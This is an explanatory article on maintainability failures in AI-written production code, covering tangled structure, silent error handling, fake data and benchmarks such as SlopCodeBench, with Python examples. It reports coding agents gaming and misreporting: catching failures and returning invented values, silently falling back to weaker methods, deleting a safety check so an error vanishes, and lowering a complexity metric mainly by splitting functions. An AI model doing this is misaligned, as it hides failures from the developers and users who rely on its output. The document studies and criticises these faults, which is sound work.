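# Maintainability failures in AI-written code: tangled structure, hidden errors and fake data in production services

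## What makes code maintainable, and how AI-written code reaches production

Maintainability is how easily the next person to work on a piece of software can understand, correct and extend it. Developers keep modifying most software for years after its first release, because tax rules change, customers want new features and other companies alter the systems it connects to. Code that nobody can safely change is therefore a problem for its owner even while it works.

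Since 2025, a growing share of new code has come from coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase (all of a program's code), edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human input. Their code usually runs and often passes its tests, the small programs that check whether other code behaves as expected. But it may still hide its own failures, return invented data instead of real data, or be hard to change. These faults matter most in production, the live version of a service, where they can affect real users and real data.

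Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models in its engineering, says good code must work and must be something another engineer can understand and build on. Anthropic has measurements of whether code works, such as the share of sessions in which its coding agent finished a task without correction, but it relies on staff opinion for the second requirement. Its staff do not all agree, though many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. This difference in evidence is understandable, because engineers can see the same day whether code works but learn how maintainable it is only when they have to change it.

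### From request to live service

A code change begins when a customer reports a bug or a manager wants a feature, and someone writes it up as an issue, an entry in the project's list of work. A developer then edits files in the repository, which stores the code and the history of every change to it, and saves each set of edits as a commit. The developer runs the existing tests, adds new ones for the new behaviour, and opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. A server usually then runs all the tests again. A second developer reads the changes, comments on them, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves them. Someone merges the approved changes into the main codebase, and deployment puts the new version on the machines that serve users. Many teams automate deployment, so that a merged change is live within minutes.

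A coding agent can take the developer's place for most of this. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub by August 2025. In the paper's illustrative example, GitHub's own agent, Copilot, received an issue, wrote the code and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and Copilot replied and made the correction in another commit. Not every agent could respond to reviewers this way at the time.

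AI-written code can reach production with very little human involvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* that engineers at Spotify send instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from their phones on the way to work. They can merge the finished bug fix or feature to production before they reach the office, which leaves little time for anyone to read the code closely.

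Elsewhere, the extra code waits for review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied work records from 718 firms and used differences in when they adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding agents made writing code more productive, but reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. As a result, much of the gain never reached the firms' software output. Reviewers would normally also ask whether the code will be easy to change, so a hurried review removes the main check on maintainability. Some companies now have an AI review code before a person does. Anthropic has Claude read every proposed change before it merges, and estimates from past incidents on claude.ai that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

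### An order service and its shipping price

Consider an online shop whose order service must know the cost of delivery before the customer pays. It gets the price from the delivery company's web service, a program that other programs contact over the internet. A sound version of the function that does this, in the programming language Python, is short:

```python
from decimal import Decimal, InvalidOperation

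import requests

from settings import PRICE_URL


class ShippingPriceUnavailable(Exception):
    """The delivery company gave no usable price."""


def get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams):
    try:
        response = requests.get(
            PRICE_URL,
            params={"postcode": postcode, "weight": weight_grams},
            timeout=5,
        )
        response.raise_for_status()
        return Decimal(str(response.json()["price"]))
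    except (requests.RequestException, KeyError,
            TypeError, InvalidOperation) as error:
        raise ShippingPriceUnavailable(postcode) from error
```

The function sends the postcode and the parcel's weight to the delivery company and gives up if the company's server sends nothing for five seconds. `raise_for_status` checks whether the server reported an error. If there was no error, the function returns the price from the reply.

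The code after `except` deals with failures. An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails, and it stops the program unless some code handles it. The function handles only the failures its author could foresee: a broken connection or an error from the server, a reply with no price, and a price that is not a number. It turns each into one specific exception, `ShippingPriceUnavailable`, and attaches the original error so that a developer can trace the cause. The caller, the part of the program that requested the price, decides what the shop should do next. The checkout page might ask the customer to try again in a few minutes, while a nightly job might put the order aside.

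An exception helps maintainers by pointing to the fault. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from librealsense, an Intel software library. Copilot had replaced a plain number in a script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script failed with an error when it reached the unknown name, and a maintainer added the missing definition, but the mistake had already been in the repository for more than three weeks.

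A program can also respond to failure with a fallback, a substitute value or method. Fallbacks are often sensible. For example, the shop's owners may decide to charge a flat rate whenever the delivery company is unreachable, tell the customer that the rate is an estimate, and log each time this happens. A silent fallback makes the same substitution without notifying the caller, the user or the operator, so the people who could correct the price don't know they need to.

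### What a passing test proves

A developer who tests this function will not want to contact the real delivery company, whose service may be slow and whose prices may change overnight. The usual solution is a test double, a stand-in for a real component used inside a test. The commonest kind is a mock, and here the first line of the test sets one up:

```python
def test_returns_the_quoted_price(requests_mock):
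    requests_mock.get(PRICE_URL, json={"price": "7.90"})
    assert get_shipping_price("10115", 800) == Decimal("7.90")
```

The mock returns a price of 7.90 for every request, and the test passes if the function returns 7.90. The sound version passes, but so does a four-hundred-line version, and so does a function whose entire body is `return Decimal("7.90")`, which makes no request at all. A version that returns a price of zero whenever the connection fails also passes, because the connection never fails in this test.

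More tests would expose some of these problems. A second test with a different price would catch the constant, and a test with a broken connection would catch the zero. But each test covers only a case that someone thought of, and a mock reproduces only what its author believes about the real component. If the delivery company renames the `price` field to `amount`, the mocked test will still pass while every real request fails. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. A passing test shows that the tested behaviour currently works under the test's conditions, but not whether untested behaviour works or how hard the code will be to change.

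### Three different faults

The four-hundred-line version has a tangled structure. Suppose it not only fetches the price but also checks the stock, works out the tax, applies discounts and updates the customer's record, with special cases for several countries nested inside one another. Every customer pays the right amount. But when the shop signs up a second delivery company, a developer must understand all four hundred lines to change a few of them. A correction for one country may also break the price for another.

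Hidden errors cause harm while the service is running. The version that returns zero contains a broad exception handler, which is code that catches every kind of failure, including those its author did not foresee. It works correctly until the delivery company has an outage. Then every customer gets free delivery, while the order pages load normally and no alarm sounds. The shop may only discover the problem weeks later, from its accounts.

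Fake data means invented, sample or hard-coded values (values written directly into the code) that production code presents as real. It can cause errors even when no service is down. The function that always returns 7.90 gives the wrong price on every order unless the true price is 7.90. The number looks plausible, so neither the customer nor the shop has an obvious reason to question it.

These faults can occur together. A function that catches every failure and then returns an invented 7.90 both hides an error and serves fake data, and a reviewer will find both harder to spot if the function is tangled. The distinction still matters when judging a change because the faults have different effects. Tangled structure makes future work slow and expensive, and the developers who do that work will notice. Hidden errors and fake data also make the running service wrong while it still appears healthy.

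### Code smells and technical debt

A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to maintain without necessarily making it fail, such as an overlong function or the same block of code pasted into five places. Many smells can be found by static analysis tools, which check code against a long list of rules without running it. Liu and colleagues ran such tools on files before and after each AI-written commit and found that 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, depending on the assistant. In one commit by Claude, for example, ESLint flagged code that set the same option twice. Static analysis can also flag an error handler that catches everything, but it can't check a delivery price in the code against what the delivery company really charges.

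Technical debt is the future work that developers create by choosing a quicker but poorer design now. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, in a conference report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios. He compared releasing a first version of code to taking out a loan. A little debt speeds up development as long as the developers soon repay it by rewriting the code. The interest is the extra time they spend working with code that is not quite right until they rewrite it.

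Liu and colleagues apply the term "technical debt" more broadly, to code smells, incorrect behaviour and security weaknesses. The metaphor fits tangled structure best, because the harm comes later. It fits the shop with the invented shipping price less well, because that shop is already charging its customers the wrong amount. Cunningham also assumed that the borrower knew about the loan, but a team that merges an agent's code without reading it doesn't know how much debt it has taken on.

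### How much code AI writes

Published figures for the share of code written by AI are high and rising, but they count different things. Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amplifying (2026), a site that ranks coding agents, summarises a stock market filing of October 26 in which the share was over 90% of internal code contributions by September. The news agency Europa Press also reported 90% in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

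Anthropic's older figures need to be read more carefully. Its *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* put the share at 70–90%, but this was for code written "with Claude Code assistance", which can include code that people wrote with some help. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already speaking of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide share of merged lines was nearer 50%. Its estimate came closer to 90% only when it also included useful code that is never merged, such as single-use scripts.

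Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. He put the share at 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The same article cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. This figure averages personal guesses and combines code that AI wrote with code it helped with. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

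GitHub counts pull requests instead of lines of code. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe*, from the company's developer conference in October, that agents started 40% of them. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), that figure is for September 2026, when agents wrote the first draft of about 110 million pull requests, and the share in March was 17%. People may have rewritten or rejected many of these drafts, and GitHub's count does not measure their quality.

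The volume of code has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the real productivity gain is almost certainly smaller. According to Amplifying's summary, the company's filing gives a third-quarter average of more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the two figures may not use the same measure. Even with an eightfold increase, an engineer who spends as many hours on review as in 2024 has about an eighth as much time for each line.

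## How to recognise and measure tangled structure

Reviewers can recognise tangled structure even when they have little time for each line, because its signs are visible without running the code. Software can count some of these signs, and researchers have used the counts to compare coding agents with one another and with human developers.

### Signs in the code

The clearest sign of tangled structure is one function that keeps growing. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had coding agents build programs and then extend them several times. One program, `forge`, manages computing resources from the command line. Claude Opus 4.7 first wrote it with a 38-line `main()` function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. After seven extensions, `main()` had 240 lines. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two branches for each of seven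 options, for example one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. All seven pairs followed the same pattern, so one helper function could have replaced them.

Those pairs are also copied blocks. Copies take little effort to write, but anyone who corrects a mistake in one must find and correct the others.

Another sign is a chain of special cases inside a loop. The shop from the previous section might calculate the delivery charge for a whole order like this:

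```python
def order_shipping(parcels, country, express):
    total = Decimal("0")
    for parcel in parcels:
        if parcel.carrier == "north":
            total += north_price(parcel)
        elif country == "CH" and parcel.weight_grams > 2000:
            total += south_price(parcel) + CUSTOMS_FEE
        else:
            total += south_price(parcel)
        if express:
            total += EXPRESS_FEE
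    return total
```

This is still readable, but each new delivery company or country adds another `elif`, and the order of the conditions begins to matter. A better design gives each company its own pricing function and has the loop look up the right one, so the loop doesn't change when the shop adds a company. In a blog post on the benchmark, Orlanski describes the same choice in a code search program, where agents had to add a new kind of search rule. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a 140-line function. Orlanski's own version has five lines, because each rule contains its own matching code.

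Agents also rewrite helpers and library functions that already exist. John D. Cook's *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes work with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, mostly in Python, in which the agent wrote similar but slightly different helpers in different modules. It commonly wrote two to three times as much code as the task needed. It also gave functions 10 to 20 arguments instead of grouping related ones, and did not split a file on its own even at 10,000 lines. In one session the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and getting it to shorten and simplify them took four hours. This is one developer's experience, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of research on the quality of AI-written code, also lists excess length as a recurring finding. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports on new benchmarks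 in which agents wrote better code than before but rebuilt existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions.

Needless layers are harder to see because each function may be short and tidy, so a reviewer who only looks for long functions will miss some of them. The reader may have to follow calls through several functions before reaching the code that does the work. John D. Cook complains of functions named after how they work internally instead of their purpose, which forced the reader through several layers to learn what the code was for. Models can differ in how they tangle code. Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to duplicate code and sprawl while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many abstractions, and that both still produced oversized functions.

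### Cyclomatic complexity

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. Thomas McCabe introduced it in 1976. A tool counts the points where the code can go one of two ways and adds one. Each `if`, `elif` and loop counts, and so does each `and` or `or` inside a condition. `order_shipping` has five such points: the `for`, the first `if`, the `elif`, the `and` and the last `if`. The `else` adds nothing because it is the other branch of a decision already counted. The function's complexity is therefore six.

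Cyclomatic complexity matters to testers as well as readers because a test may have to cover each path through the code. Radon, a popular Python code analysis tool, treats values above 10 as high, although some teams set a stricter limit. In `forge`, the complexity of `main()` rose with every extension, from 13 to 92.

Cyclomatic complexity is a poor measure of how hard the paths through a function are to follow. Twenty `elif` lines that each return the name of a country score 21, the same as twenty conditions nested inside one another, though the nested conditions are much harder to read. The score also doesn't reflect names, duplication or the links between functions. Reviewers can use a high value to decide where to look, but they still have to read the function.

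### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues wanted to describe a whole codebase and follow it over time. They defined two measures, one for concentrated complexity and one for redundant code:

```text
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10
            ÷ mass of all functions

verbosity = flagged or cloned lines ÷ all lines
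```

The square root reduces the influence of length, so that a long but simple function does not dominate. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the shop's order service has four functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the address | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Weigh the parcel | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Fetch the price | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Process the order | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |

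The total mass is 200. Only the last function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75.

Now suppose an agent splits the last function into three functions of 36 lines each, with complexities of 6, 6 and 5. They contain the same 14 decisions as before, and the eight extra lines only define and call the new functions. No function now exceeds the cutoff, so erosion falls from 0.75 to 0. Erosion would fall just as far if the agent had split the function at arbitrary places and named the pieces `part_one`, `part_two` and `part_three`, which would probably make the code harder to follow than before.

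In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on SlopCodeBench's problems. After each change to the code, some agents received general advice on clean code and a list of the functions they had just edited whose complexity exceeded 6. Others received only the advice. With the list, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 throughout, while GPT-6 Luna ended at 0.696 with the advice alone. The researchers then recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For GPT-6 Luna, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, so most of it depended on splitting functions.

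The splits may still have been useful, because the recalculation undoes good splits as well as arbitrary ones. The number of branches in these three models' programs also fell by 14% to 21%. The researchers read the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a developer could test separately. Still, a low erosion score is weak evidence of good structure once an agent knows that someone is measuring it.

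Erosion can disagree with other measures of structure even without such pressure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared agents working in two software architectures, and the erosion scores showed the opposite of its main structural result.

Verbosity depends even more on the choices of the benchmark's creators. It is the share of lines that are cloned, flagged or both. A cloned line belongs to a block with the same structure as another block, and a flagged line matches a listed pattern that the creators consider wasteful. If a program of 1,000 lines has 200 flagged and 150 cloned lines, and 50 of these are both, its verbosity is 0.30. Snorkel AI's leaderboard site, *SlopCode Bench*, lists some of the patterns, such as finding the larger of two numbers by hand instead of calling `max()`, or converting data to text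 and straight back just to copy it.

Some of these judgements are debatable. Orlanski and colleagues treat variables that the code uses only once as a sign of verbosity, whereas John D. Cook faults agents for repeating an expression instead of giving it a meaningful name. The list of patterns has also grown, from 137 rules in the paper to 205 on the site. Claude Opus 4.6 has a verbosity of 0.44 in the paper and 0.318 on the site, while its erosion is nearly the same, at 0.75 and 0.737. Verbosity scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the rules.

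Asking an AI model to rate the code requires no fixed rules. Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil, says that this is probably the industry's most common method but that it rarely works.

### SlopCodeBench

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and run tests on the result, so an agent can do well with code that the next developer would have to rewrite. SlopCodeBench, which was designed to expose this, has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives a new specification and must extend its own code.

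The code search program shows why early choices matter. The first checkpoint only requires searching Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has scattered Python-specific code throughout the program must rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

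The specifications describe only what a user or another program can observe, such as commands and their output. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. It cannot see the tests, and it starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so it has to work from the existing code. In the main runs, the researchers instructed the agent to solve the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." The benchmark does not depend on a particular programming language, but the researchers ran it only in Python.

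A checkpoint passes the strict score only if the program passes every test, including those from all earlier checkpoints. One early mistake that the agent never corrects can therefore fail every later checkpoint. The isolated score leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core score covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models:

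| Model | Strict (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.51 | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7 | 56.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | $0.85 |
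| GLM 5.1 | 9.7 | 40.3 | 0.71 | 0.41 | $1.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 57.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 | $2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.1 | 57.7 | 0.75 | 0.44 | $1.96 |
| Composer 2 | 6.1 | 52.6 | 0.72 | 0.45 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.1 | 53.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 | $0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 0.72 | 0.44 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.3 Spark | 3.1 | 29.1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | $0.20 |
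| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 28.1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | $0.34 |

The best strict score was 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints, and no agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The strict score is harsh because many hidden tests cover unusual inputs that the agent has to anticipate. The best isolated score was 28.1%, also from GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core score, but its erosion was among the worst. Code can therefore meet most of the specification's explicit requirements and still be badly tangled.

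Structure usually got worse as the agents kept working. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the worst function grew from 27.5 to 69.0. Most of the new redundancy came from copying. Structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed. Prompts that asked for cleaner code lowered the starting levels of erosion and verbosity but did not stop the structure from getting worse.

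Checkpoints also became more expensive, costing on average 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start. There is little evidence that tangled structure caused this. Erosion had a correlation of only 0.17 with the cost of the next checkpoint, compared with 0.50 for code length. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Erosion was also almost unrelated to whether the agent passed the next checkpoint, with a correlation of −0.02. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the formula, with different cutoffs and different weights for length, and none did much better. Erosion describes how a program is built, but on this benchmark it does not predict much about later cost or success. The programs may be too small, or the runs too short, for poor structure to have much effect.

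### Later models

The models in the table date from spring 2026 or earlier. Snorkel AI has since added newer models to its leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, at its extra-high reasoning setting, now has the best strict score, at 16.33%. It passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 did in the paper. Core scores have improved more, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 73.98%.

Erosion has not shown the same improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.559 at the extra-high setting and 0.701 at medium, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.658, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.700, all worse than GPT-5.5's 0.49. GPT-6 Astra's two results suggest that more reasoning may improve structure, although the runs also used different versions of the software that operates the agent. The leaderboard's newer verbosity figures are unusable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it lists a flagged share of 0.893 and a verbosity of 0.376, but verbosity includes every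 flagged line, so it can't be lower than the flagged share.

Chapados and colleagues also ran their four models without advice or feedback. At the last checkpoint, erosion averaged roughly 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.71 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.63 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.43 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These numbers are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's because they exclude test code and describe only the finished programs. Still, the problem persisted in models released in the second half of 2026, and its extent varied widely between them.

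### Is human code any better?

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, to find out what is normal. They took up to 30 commits from each, 13,667 in all.

| | Human repositories | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |

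On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Only 18 of the 473 repositories exceeded the agents' average verbosity. A high score can have an ordinary explanation. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, one of the 18, scored 0.451 for verbosity, and it repeats a lot of code because it has a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The agents wrote new, fairly short command-line tools and web services, while the human code came from maintained projects whose developers had years to tidy it. The worst human code is probably missing from the sample, because people tend to abandon projects that become too tangled to change. A mature library also contains many small, simple functions, which lower its erosion, whereas a short command-line tool may consist mostly of one large function that reads the user's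 options. The maintainers also presumably cared about the future of their code, which the agents' instructions did not mention.

Some of the data count against these objections. Repositories with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) had an average erosion of 0.33, and those with more than 10,000 had 0.37. If maturity explained the gap, hobby projects should look more like the agents' programs than famous frameworks do. Some of the newer human commits probably also contain AI-written code, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

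The comparison of speed is weaker. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as per sampled commit in the human repositories. But a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature, while a commit may only correct a spelling mistake, and years may separate two sampled commits. The share of histories in which quality declined at all is more informative, and on that measure agents and humans differ little in verbosity. A proper test would give experienced developers the same 36 problems and reveal the same specifications one at a time. Until someone runs it, the evidence that erosion rises within the agents' own runs is stronger than the evidence for how much worse they do than people.

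### Studies that used the same problems

Other researchers have compared people and models on identical tasks, but used much smaller programs. Their results are mixed, and some favour AI.

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) used SonarQube, a static analysis tool, to compare GPT-4o's solutions to problems from programming websites with human ones. SonarQube reported far fewer bugs in the AI-written code at every level of difficulty. In most cases, it also estimated that the average issue in that code would take less time to fix. For introductory problems, the estimate was 3.75 minutes for code GPT-4o wrote from a simple prompt and 7.20 minutes for human-written code.

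With the simple prompt, GPT-4o's odds of producing a code smell on introductory problems were 3.57 times as high as people's. On harder problems, the difference was not statistically significant. When the prompt also contained example solutions, GPT-4o's odds on competition problems were about half as high as people's, but those examples were human solutions to the same problem.

SonarQube's "bugs" are violations of its rules, and code without any can still fail to solve the problem. The researchers ran 15 solutions of each kind. All the human solutions worked, compared with 8 of GPT-4o's with the simple prompt and 13 with the examples. A version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on such problems wrote some of the cleanest code according to SonarQube, but only 7 of its 15 solutions worked. SonarQube's severity levels can also mislead. One "critical" issue was an unused library import, which a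 developer can fix by deleting the line.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) object in *AI-Generated Smells* that such counts mix trivial untidiness with real structural faults. They used a different tool, PyExamine, to check solutions to 90 contest problems, including one human solution to each. It found 11 overlong functions in the code from Qwen3-Coder 480B (the largest model), 7 in that from Qwen3-Coder 30B, 5 in that from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 in the human code. With more detailed instructions and a code template, the count rose to 13 for Qwen3-Coder 480B and 8 for Gemini.

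Their other results are more mixed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had only 2 overlong functions, and Llama 3.3 had none. In four cases, a variable in the human code belonged to a whole class although only some of its functions used it, a fault that appeared in none of the models' code. Without two kinds of smell that the researchers found unreliable, PyExamine's counts were 7 for the human code, 14 for the largest Qwen model, 8 for Gemini, 4 for DeepSeek and none for Llama. But these counts compare human solutions that had all passed their tests with first attempts by the models, which might not work. Zhu and colleagues note that the smaller models often stopped at a short, inadequate answer, which leaves little room for smells.

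The studies also differ on the effect of difficulty. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found significantly more smells per solution in AI-written code than in human code, and the smells generally increased with task complexity. Santa Molison and colleagues found that AI-written code compared worst with human code on the easiest problems. The two studies used different tools and problem sets, and smell counts depend heavily on both. Contest solutions are also a low standard for maintainability, since people usually write them to solve one puzzle and never return to them.

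Zhu and colleagues also studied larger programs built by MetaGPT, in which several AI agents play the roles of a software team. Using Qwen3-Coder 480B, it built five applications four times each, from increasingly detailed descriptions. Across these 20 projects, the number of lines had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of architectural smells, which are faults in how the parts of a program depend on one another. The researchers call this a law that quality falls as volume grows. But they counted smells per project, and a longer program has more places for a smell to occur, so the correlation does not show that its code is worse line for line. They also did not compare these projects with human-written applications.

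Their description of the faults is more useful to a reviewer. The prompts told the agents to divide the code into modules, and the agents did split it into separate files. But they often scattered related behaviour across several files, so a developer would have to edit many files to change one feature. Erosion can't detect this because it measures only the complexity inside each function, not how functions depend on one another.

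## How to recognise code that hides its errors

Code that hides its errors may be short and easy to read, unlike tangled code, which a reviewer can often spot from the length of a function. The running program also gives no sign of trouble, so the reviewer has to find each operation that can fail and work out who would learn of the failure. In *AIRA*, an inspection method for AI-written code, Parris (2026) calls the property to look for "failure truthfulness", meaning that a program's visible results accurately show whether it succeeded or failed.

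The forms below run roughly from the most concealing, which leaves no trace, to the least, which reports a failure but loses its cause.

### Catching everything and doing nothing

The most complete way to hide an error in Python takes two lines, `except:` and `pass`. The first catches every exception, even the one that Python raises when someone presses Ctrl+C to stop the program. The second does nothing. Liu and colleagues, who counted 41,374 broad exception handlers in AI-written commits, give this example from ArchiveBox, an open-source program for saving copies of web pages:

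```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

Claude Code wrote this error handler while changing how ArchiveBox loads metadata from a file. If the file is missing or damaged, the handler hides the error and the program continues without the file's contents. The program may then use whatever `data` held before, or fail later at a correct line. The call to `open` also doesn't specify a text encoding, so the result can depend on the computer's default. A file with accented letters might load on the developer's machine but fail on a user's, and the handler would hide that failure too. A fix for the handler followed within hours.

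If a program can run without a particular file, the handler should catch only `FileNotFoundError`, so that a damaged file still raises an error. In a handler that narrow, even `pass` can be correct. For example, a clean-up job that deletes a temporary file can ignore the error if the file is already gone.

### Logging a warning and returning a default

As an example of typical AI-written code, Parris shows a function that tries to save some data, logs a warning if this fails, and returns the status "ok" in both cases. A caller that relies on the status may tell a user that the data is safe when it is lost. The shop's shipping function can have the same fault:

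```python
def get_shipping_price(postcode, weight_grams):
    try:
        response = requests.get(
            PRICE_URL,
            params={"postcode": postcode, "weight": weight_grams},
            timeout=5,
        )
        return Decimal(str(response.json()["price"]))
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Shipping price lookup failed")
        return Decimal("0")
```

Suppose the delivery company's price service is down for three hours, 2,000 orders arrive each hour, and the true price averages $8. The handler returns 0 for all 6,000 orders, so the customers pay nothing for delivery. The delivery company still charges the shop 6,000 × $8 = $48,000. No error appears, and the handler logs 6,000 warnings that nobody will see unless someone has set an alarm for them.

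The sound version of the function raises `ShippingPriceUnavailable` instead, and the checkout page asks customers to try again later. This also costs money, because some of them won't come back. If the shop earns $15 on an average order when the customer pays for delivery, the exception would cost as much as the silent zero only if it drove away 3,200 of the 6,000 customers. Failed checkouts are also hard to miss, so the staff can limit the loss. After ten minutes, when about 330 customers have seen the message, the owners can choose to charge a flat rate until the service recovers.

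The broad handler can also lose money when there is no outage, because `except Exception` catches mistakes in the function itself. If a developer misspells `PRICE_URL`, Python raises a `NameError`, the handler catches it, and every customer gets free delivery until someone notices. The undefined constant that Copilot left in librealsense stopped the script with an error, but a handler like this one would have caught the error and let the script continue.

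### Returning an empty list that looks like "no results"

The shop's staff might have a page that lists the parcels the delivery company could not deliver:

```python
def undelivered_parcels(day):
    try:
        return carrier.find_undelivered(day)
    except ConnectionError:
        return []
```

This handler is narrow, so a rule against broad handlers would not flag it. But it returns an empty list when the connection fails, which is also the normal result when no parcels are missing, so the staff will conclude that every parcel arrived. The function should let the exception through or return a value the page can show as "unknown".

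*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, June 2026) describes a failure that was hard to diagnose in a personal-assistant system running on a Mac. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because macOS denied the scheduled jobs access to it. During the investigation, macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before finding the denials in the operating system's log. The tools now capture error messages separately and label a denied request as denied.

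### Switching to a weaker method unannounced

Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network, suits this task. But agents given such a task usually add a cruder method in case the first one fails:

```python
def group_pages(pages):
    try:
        return louvain_groups(pages)
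    except Exception:
        return group_alphabetically(pages)
```

Every page still ends up in a group, so a quick look at the output may not reveal which method produced it. If a mistake in `louvain_groups` makes it fail every time, the wiki will never use the Louvain method. Returning the name of the method along with the groups would make the switch visible.

A log entry alone may not be enough to reveal an error. In Wu's system, one function looked for a registry file in three places, but the live system kept the file somewhere else. The function fell back to a mode without filtering and logged this, but nobody read the log line for five days. A related feature, which should have saved health scores, never ran. The tests all passed because their files used the same wrong layout that the function expected.

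### Removing a safety check

An agent can also make an error disappear by deleting the check that raises it. In the shop's code, the change might look like this, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before the new one:

```diff
-    if parcel.weight_grams <= 0:
-        raise ValueError("Parcel has no weight")
+    # TODO: restore weight check
```

The error message is gone, and parcels with no recorded weight now go through, perhaps at the lowest price.

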